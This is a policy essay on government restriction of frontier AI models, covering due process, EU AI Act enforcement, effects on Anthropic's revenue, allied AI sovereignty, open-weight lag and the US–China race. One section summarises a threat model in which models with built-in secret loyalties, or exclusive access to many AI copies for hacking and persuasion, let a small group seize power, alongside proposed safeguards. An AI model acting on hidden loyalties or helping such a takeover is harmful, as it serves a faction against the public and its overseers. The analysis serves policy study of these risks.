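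The law has long let governments act on a suspected danger before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize 47 barrels of allegedly rotten poultry before the owner had a hearing, because people might have eaten the meat in the meantime. Someone who believes that a model could help cause a catastrophe has a much stronger case than Chicago did, and officials who waited for certainty would deserve blame if waiting turned out to be a mistake.

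This is a good argument for letting officials act first and for keeping some evidence from the public, but not for letting them avoid ever justifying the decision. The Court allowed the seizure in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* partly because the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the poultry had been fit to eat. Similarly, the need to protect an intelligence source is a reason to hear a case in private, but not to withhold the evidence from the judge. *Reynolds* shows the risk of withholding it, because the judges trusted the Air Force and ended up protecting a report about poor maintenance.

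### Europe's published powers

The EU also claims the power to inspect advanced models and take them off the market, but it has put that power in a public statute. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to tell whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

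| | United States, June 2026 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models | classified threshold for review | general-purpose models, with extra duties for those presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| What the developer is told | no published reasons required for an export-control letter | legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fine; for access to the model, also the reasons |
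| Who evaluates | government agencies, led by the NSA | the AI Office or independent experts it appoints |
| How a model comes off the market | a licence requirement that applies at once | a request under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Penalty and review | export penalties; few grounds for suing | fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce |

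RUSI says the contrast is arguably "the heart of the matter", because it shows that a government can insist on seeing a model without keeping its reasons secret. The EU's threshold for systemic risk also gives attackers almost no useful information, because a training compute threshold doesn't reveal what the AI Office tests for.

The European system has weaknesses of its own. The AI Office has to consult a board of member-state representatives before it evaluates a model, which is sensible for routine inspections but slow in an emergency. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator, and the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining the term. Because national security remains the responsibility of member states, a French or German intelligence agency could still keep a model to itself without answering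 to the Commission.

So far the Commission has mostly prepared to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It published the code of practice and guidelines for developers in July 2025, and most of the leading American companies signed the code, though Meta refused. Its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use them. Articles 91 and 92 don't require it to announce a request, so outsiders might not hear of the first serious one until it led to a fine or a lawsuit. The EU's rule is better on paper, but it is not yet clear how the Commission would act if it believed a model was dangerous and had two days to respond.

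### Does withholding AI from the public hand it to the state?

A model that the public can't use may still be available to its developer and to the government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that this could eventually let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, or developers might build in secret loyalties that pass every test. The third danger, exclusive access, bears most directly on restriction. It could develop roughly as follows:

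1. One project gets far ahead of the others, perhaps because its AI systems speed up their own development.
2. Its leaders, or officials who supervise it, limit the strongest systems to a few people. Security gives them a respectable reason.
3. Those people run many copies on work such as planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. An ordinary plotter would have to recruit experts for this, any of whom might refuse or talk.
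4. They use the results to gain more power, for example by compromising rivals or military networks, until they can take control and nobody can effectively resist.

The pathway is speculative. Its first step is the most doubtful because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are only months apart. A group with a three-month lead in hacking would still need armed people to hold a capital city, and they could refuse. The argument becomes much stronger if AI starts to accelerate AI research or if armies have already automated much of their forces.

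It is also unclear how much withholding a model from the public adds to the risk of a coup. Governments already control nuclear weapons and most signals intelligence exclusively, usually without a coup. But those programmes need thousands of staff, and a president who wanted to misuse them would need many of those people to cooperate. An AI system that does the work of thousands removes that obstacle. Releasing the system to the public wouldn't fully restore it, because the group with the most computing power could run far more copies than anyone else.

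Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, strengthen oversight of the leading projects and buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. None of this requires releasing the systems to the public. A legislature's auditors or a court could receive the same model as the executive, which would make it harder for one branch to outwit the others.

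Sharing a model with more institutions gives thieves more targets, so this proposal conflicts with the misuse argument. The conflict is manageable if the new users reach the model through secure servers and never hold the weights. The proposed rules also have to bind the head of state, which is a harder problem. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for insisting on two limits of its own, and a developer that trained a model to refuse help with a coup could be excluded too. Few officials would want to defend such an exclusion in public, but they might not have to if the process were secret.

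A developer that withholds a model on its own initiative also keeps exclusive access to it, and voters can't remove the company's chief executive. Anyone who objects to the state having exclusive access should therefore be at least as worried when a company has it. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts the present administration more than most, still wants the executive branch to have a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. That seems right, because otherwise the developer alone would decide whether to restrict it.

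### What better checks would cost

Some remedies would do very little harm to security. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) suggests copying older export rules, which published limits such as encryption key length but kept assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could publish a limit on training compute or a list of abilities that trigger a review, and keep the tests secret. Some developers would stay just under the limit, so officials could keep the power to review models below it, provided they explained their reasons to someone outside the agency each time.

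A time limit would have even smaller drawbacks. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under the same rule, the June order would have expired on 26 June unless officials had shown a judge their evidence. A judge might let a dangerous model return, but that risk is small if the government can ask for an extension. A developer could also try to wait out the two weeks without fixing anything, so the extension should depend on whether the flaw is still there.

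If an appeal suspended a government order restricting a model, every company would have a reason to appeal, and a dangerous model could stay in use until the court ruled. Leaving the order in force until a judge decides avoids this, and a deadline for the ruling would keep a wrongly restricted company from losing months of sales. The judge would have to see the secret evidence, and so would someone able to challenge it. Britain uses special advocates for this, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material but generally can't discuss it with the person they represent. They would struggle to challenge evidence about a jailbreak that only the company's engineers fully understand. Giving a few of those engineers security clearance would work better, though it would somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

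The Center for American Progress also proposes letting Congress override a restriction. This would be weaker than it sounds because, since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If a restriction instead ended after, say, 90 days unless Congress voted to keep it, the government would have to win Congress's support. But a restriction that was still needed could lapse because Congress failed to vote on it.

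Incident reports should go to someone other than the official who threatens the companies. In American aviation, for example, pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot has reported promptly. Anonymity would be harder to preserve among frontier AI developers because there are only a handful of them. The government would also have to give up some punishments, but it would probably learn about more jailbreaks, so security might improve on balance.

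Outside reviewers with clearance could judge whether the evidence supports a restriction and publish their conclusion without the details. This remedy creates the most security risk, because testing stronger models properly requires deeper access and each tester's account gives a thief another way in. RUSI would apply long-standing information security rules, giving reviewers only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. That limits the damage from a breach, though it may also limit what reviewers find.

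Reviewers also need protection from the government they review. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had clearance to examine secret programmes, but in January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without enough members to act. A similar board for AI would need a fixed budget and members whom the president can't easily dismiss, but recent court decisions make protection from dismissal hard to guarantee. Congress might do better to put the reviewers in its own audit office, whose investigators have shown that they can test chatbots.

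## What do the restrictions do to competition?

When a government restricts one company's AI, rivals get a chance to win its customers, even if every official acted lawfully and in good faith. Countries compete in the same way, since a customer in Paris or Nairobi who can't rely on an American model will look for another one. Some of these effects are already visible in contracts and revenue, but others are still predictions, often from people with money at stake.

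### What happened to Anthropic

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026, updated in October) suggests that the government was a small customer of Anthropic. The Pentagon's award was worth at most $200 million, and the only Anthropic contract in the federal spending database was an $18,960 contract with the State Department. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects a full year's sales from recent ones, was $14 billion in mid-February and more than $47 billion in May. Even at the February rate, the full Pentagon award equalled about 1.4 per cent of a year's sales.

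Losing defence contractors as customers could have cost Anthropic more. After Defense Secretary Hegseth's post of 27 February, some contractors stopped using Claude and others waited to see how the dispute would end. The law firm Goodwin (2026) told contractors to prepare for effects on their commercial and internal use of Claude, including work unrelated to any federal contract. The brief doesn't include how many contractors left or how much they had been paying.

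Consumers, by contrast, moved toward Claude, which was the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after the orders. Some people reportedly deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. Given the timing, the dispute probably caused much of this, but a free download brings in money only if the user later buys a subscription.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how its revenue changed. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives separate figures for the second and third quarters, so first-quarter revenue can be calculated by subtracting the second-quarter figure from the first-half total.

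| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Government measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | about $4.7 billion | | supply-chain designations; order to federal agencies to stop using Claude |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | about 144 per cent | one designation stays in force; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline on 12 June |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | about 47 per cent | Fable returns on 1 July; a court upholds the designation on 25 September |

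Growth slowed just after the June order, but this is weak evidence that the order caused it. Nearly the whole outage fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. The order may have made customers wary afterwards, but the slowdown has other possible explanations. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions that users disliked several of Anthropic's models that summer, that Fable's data-retention terms caused trouble, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers may also use less AI in the summer.

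A moderate loss would not show up in these figures anyway. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If a tenth of that (an invented share) had depended on the two models, 18 days offline would have cost it about $230 million, too little to pick out in a quarter when revenue rose by almost $7 billion.

Measuring the effect of the restrictions would require comparison with a similar company that officials had left alone. OpenAI is a poor comparison because the government also delayed one of its launches. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports a source's claim that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up after Astra's launch, with annualised revenue reaching $50 billion. Some of its new customers may have come from Anthropic, but OpenAI had also released a better model and cut some prices. It was looking for investors at the time, which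 gave it a reason to describe its growth favourably.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the February measures, and that the government could impose something like the June order again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one, so the warning is poor evidence that Anthropic had already lost much revenue.

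The restrictions did not scare investors away. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its target range, and the listing and related private sales raised more than $107 billion. The forecasting firm FutureSearch judged in the summer that the June order barely changed the most likely outcome but made very bad ones more likely. Its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) adds that most of the damage disappeared once Commerce lifted the order. This is one forecaster's estimate, and nobody can observe what investors would have paid had the government not intervened.

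The clearest transfer of business is at the Pentagon. In mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on a single provider (Fortune, 2026). By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. The two-thirds figure comes from the department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it published the figure.

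Excluding Anthropic may have given the Pentagon more suppliers to choose from. But those suppliers now know what happened to Anthropic when it insisted on limits to military use, so they have less reason to compete by offering better safeguards. Trade groups predicted a "chilling effect on U.S. innovation", and former defence officials and others wrote to Congress that no serious investor could build around such a market. Investors have since paid record sums for Anthropic's shares, which counts against the broader prediction. A start-up with one product and six months' cash might still be deterred, because it could not survive a dispute that hardly affected Anthropic's revenue.

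### Does early access protect the largest developers?

The government's "trusted partners" get new models before everyone else. With a month's head start, a security company can fix its own software and design products around the model. RUSI is concerned that trusted-partner status also helps companies win government contracts. The same concern applies to AI developers, since a developer that works closely with officials learns what they want to buy.

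Government reviews also cost developers money, and much of the cost is the same for a large company as for a small one. To get its models back, Anthropic promised the government technical staff and computing power. If a developer had to spend a hypothetical $50 million a year on this, it would be about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $47 billion and a quarter of revenue for one earning $200 million.

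There is some evidence from other industries, and it is mixed. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis and raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. Small banks bore a disproportionate share, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan. Abiri also cites the "sandbox" in which Britain's financial regulator has let firms test new products under supervision since 2015. Participants' funding rose by 15 per cent, and small firms that had found it hard to deal with the regulator benefited most. Some of the increase may be due to selection, because the regulator chose firms it considered promising. But it suggests that early contact with government can help newcomers when the scheme is open to all applicants. Trump's order gives firms no right to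 apply for partner status.

So far the American reviews cover only the most capable models, which small developers rarely build. A start-up can release a weaker model without asking Washington, while OpenAI has to wait. Reviews could therefore help the companies just behind the leaders, at least until their own models become capable enough to require review. Because the threshold is classified, these companies can't be sure when that will happen unless they ask.

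For a small developer, computing power is a far larger obstacle than any government review. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* notes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own infrastructure for training and running these models, and have invested in their own models and in competitors. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also took part in the private share sales around Anthropic's listing. A small developer challenging these companies would have to deal with them as suppliers and as shareholders in its rivals before it reached a government review.

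The claim that trusted-partner status will shut out smaller developers is plausible, but it is still a prediction. Because the framework was still secret in October, outsiders could not compare the companies that got early access with those that wanted it. If most of the partners turn out to be large companies, the reason could be favouritism, or it could be that large companies run the software most worth protecting.

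### Why allies want models of their own

On 12 June foreign customers learned that an argument between a developer and the US government could cut them off from a frontier model in one evening. A foreign bank or hospital that relies on such a model needs a fallback that no American official can switch off. The fallback can be worse than Fable 5 as long as it keeps the work going until the better model returns.

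RUSI expects the cut-off to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty". Its June commentary notes that the European Commission had just announced a package that includes European AI tools and more infrastructure to run them. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had announced what it called the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The Congressional Research Service says that the loss of the two models reportedly renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology.

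The June order can't have started most of these projects. Governments and defence companies need months to prepare plans of that size, and RUSI described them within weeks of the order. Chile's president presented Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, and the United Arab Emirates published its first Falcon model in 2023. The order gave the projects' supporters a better argument, but it is unknown how much extra money this will bring the projects.

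Full independence is also unlikely, as RUSI concedes. Thales UK belongs to a French group. More importantly, a British or European frontier model would probably run on Nvidia's chips, so it would still depend on American export policy. National models would nevertheless make allies less vulnerable to a sudden order, because an ally can lose access to a hosted model overnight but would keep the chips it already has. Washington could still slow the next generation of those models.

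American companies have tried to reassure Europe. After President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft promised its European customers, among other things, that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit could help in a dispute that lasts months, but it would have done little in June, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

### The turn to Chinese open weights

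Countries that can't afford a frontier model can download one. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A government that downloads such a model can adapt it to local languages and run it on its own machines, where neither the US nor the Chinese government can take it away.

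These facts show that Chinese open-weight models were already popular, but they don't show that American restrictions made them so. The models are free to download, which would attract customers even without the restrictions. RUSI predicts that tighter American control will make developing economies more reluctant to use closed American models, but it notes that the companies don't publish data on their customers worldwide. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because one engineer may download a model ten times while a million people may share a single copy.

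Customers who switch remain partly dependent on their supplier. Alibaba can't recall a copy of Qwen, but it could stop publishing new versions. Its users would then be left with an ageing model, though they would have time to find a replacement. For the United States, the switch creates a security risk as well as lost sales. Anthropic can spot an attacker using its hosted models and close the account, but nobody can do that when the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

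### How long can a closed model stay special?

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities scarce only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. RUSI calls the evidence for such figures widely cited but disputed, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

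If the lag is *L* months and the closed model had been known for *a* months when the government acted, the restriction can keep the ability scarce for at most

*L* − *a*

months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model should have caught up with it between 7 August and 7 November. Commerce sent its letter on 12 June, when two of those months had gone. Even if it had never lifted the order, it could have kept that level of ability scarce for only about 8 to 21 more weeks. It actually kept the order in force for 18 days.

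Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable had done in Amazon's test. If that is right, the lag for that ability may have been zero, and the order did not keep it from anyone willing to use Kimi.

The lag also leaves open-weight models weaker. If the length of hacking tasks that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimates, a model four months behind the frontier would manage tasks about 55 per cent as long as the frontier model's (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55), and one seven months behind about 36 per cent as long. When the best closed model can handle a task that takes an expert eight hours, the best open one could handle a task of roughly three to four and a half hours. RUSI likewise says that open models have come close on some cyber benchmarks, but that the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw is still mostly found in closed models.

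Restricting a model could lengthen the lag between American and Chinese laboratories. Chhabra (2025), a witness at a Senate hearing, said that Chinese laboratories stay close behind American ones partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They need to query the American model to do this. If distillation matters as much as Chhabra thinks, a government that restricts a model before its release might keep its abilities scarce for longer than past lags suggest. Most of that benefit is lost if the government waits until the public has used the model for several months.

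A foreign intelligence service doesn't have to wait for a published model if its country's laboratories have a better unreleased one. Restrictions therefore delay ordinary criminals more reliably than they delay China. A delay of four to seven months is useful for fixing software before criminals can attack it, but keeping an ability scarce for years would also require stopping foreign developers from publishing their models.

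### The race with China as a reason not to restrict

A lead of a few months is also an argument against restriction, because a country that pauses could lose it. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Vice President Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override such laws for frontier models, which would save both companies money.

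Anthropic has also used the argument. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) said it strongly supported efforts to maintain "America's dominance and leadership" in AI. A year later, the government cited national security when it took two of the company's models off the market.

An official can consistently want the United States to stay ahead in AI and support restrictions on it. Such an official might withhold models from foreigners and let American developers work as fast as they like. Commerce's June order tried to do this, though in practice it also stopped Americans from using the models. A pause in training or a long review is harder to reconcile with staying ahead, because it slows American developers directly.

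Abiri calls the extreme version of the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so governments should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri argues that this depends on three claims, all of which he rejects: that the leader can keep its lead, that regulation slows developers down, and that being first adds more security than hurried development takes away.

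On the first, he points to how fast the American lead has shrunk. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment. The exam results overstate the convergence, since the gap has to close once both countries' models are near full marks. The voting results don't have that problem, and their trend agrees with the short lags measured in 2026.

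Abiri supports the second claim mostly with examples from other industries. American drug reviews became much faster after Congress gave the regulator more money and fixed deadlines. California's rules on car emissions helped create a market for electric cars. He also denies that Chinese developers work without rules. Beijing has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023, and one of them held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. He admits that badly designed rules can do harm, and he thinks companies can move faster under clear rules than under "sporadic, unpredictable enforcement". By that standard, the June order was the wrong kind of regulation, and Abiri's evidence doesn't support it.

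The third claim, which gives the paper its title, is that deregulation on both sides leaves both less safe. If two countries each abolish safety tests because they expect the other to do so, and both speed up equally, neither gains on the other. Both then have untested systems at home and are exposed to whatever leaks or spreads from abroad. Abiri expects this to mean more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AI systems that nobody controls. The last two are forecasts. The July break-in is now an example of the cyberattacks, and it hit Hugging Face and OpenAI itself but no Chinese rival.

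Abiri also answers three arguments for racing. The first is that democracies must build the most powerful systems first so that those systems have good values. He replies that authoritarian states could steal such a system and modify it. The second is that researchers need access to the newest models to learn how to make them safe. He points to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on containment rules for genetic engineering after a voluntary pause, and research continued. The third is that the leader in the race accumulates advantages, while everybody shares the benefits of safety research. He answers that treaties such as the ban on chemical weapons constrained dangerous programmes without stopping defensive research.

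The answer about theft is convincing only if developers can't protect their weights, and it supports better security as much as slower development. The historical examples are less reassuring than Abiri suggests. While Western biologists followed the Asilomar rules, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Armies had also found chemical weapons less useful than other weapons, so they lost little by giving them up, and no government thinks that about AI.

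### The best case for putting leadership first

People who put American leadership first can accept that the lead is short and draw the opposite conclusion. Chhabra told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", meaning its ability to make enough AI chips. If so, the United States could lengthen its lead by keeping the best chips to itself and stopping distillation, and careless regulation would waste its one clear advantage. A lead of a few months might also matter a great deal if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, as Hendrycks and others expect. Abiri's measurements can't rule that out, because they come from a period when people still did nearly all the research.

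This reply supports keeping chips and weights secure, but it doesn't show that safety rules would end the American lead, which depends on how long they delay a model. The government held up GPT-5.6 for 13 days, about a tenth of a four-month lead. A six-month delay like Baidu's would be longer than the whole lead. Abiri's own example of successful reform, American drug review, would also be too slow, since the median review still took 9.9 months after the process had become much faster. If AI reviews took that long, Chinese developers could publish an equivalent open-weight model before the American one went on sale.

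Someone who puts leadership first can therefore support a review with a firm limit of a few weeks, particularly if it catches models that might attack American companies. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic asked for both rapid government testing of powerful models and faster deployment, so its idea of American leadership included some oversight. People who put leadership first disagree with Abiri much more about measures that take months, such as a halt in training. He wants governments to agree on limits and verify them together. Those who favour the race expect China to cheat or refuse, and would rather keep a small lead than depend on its promises.
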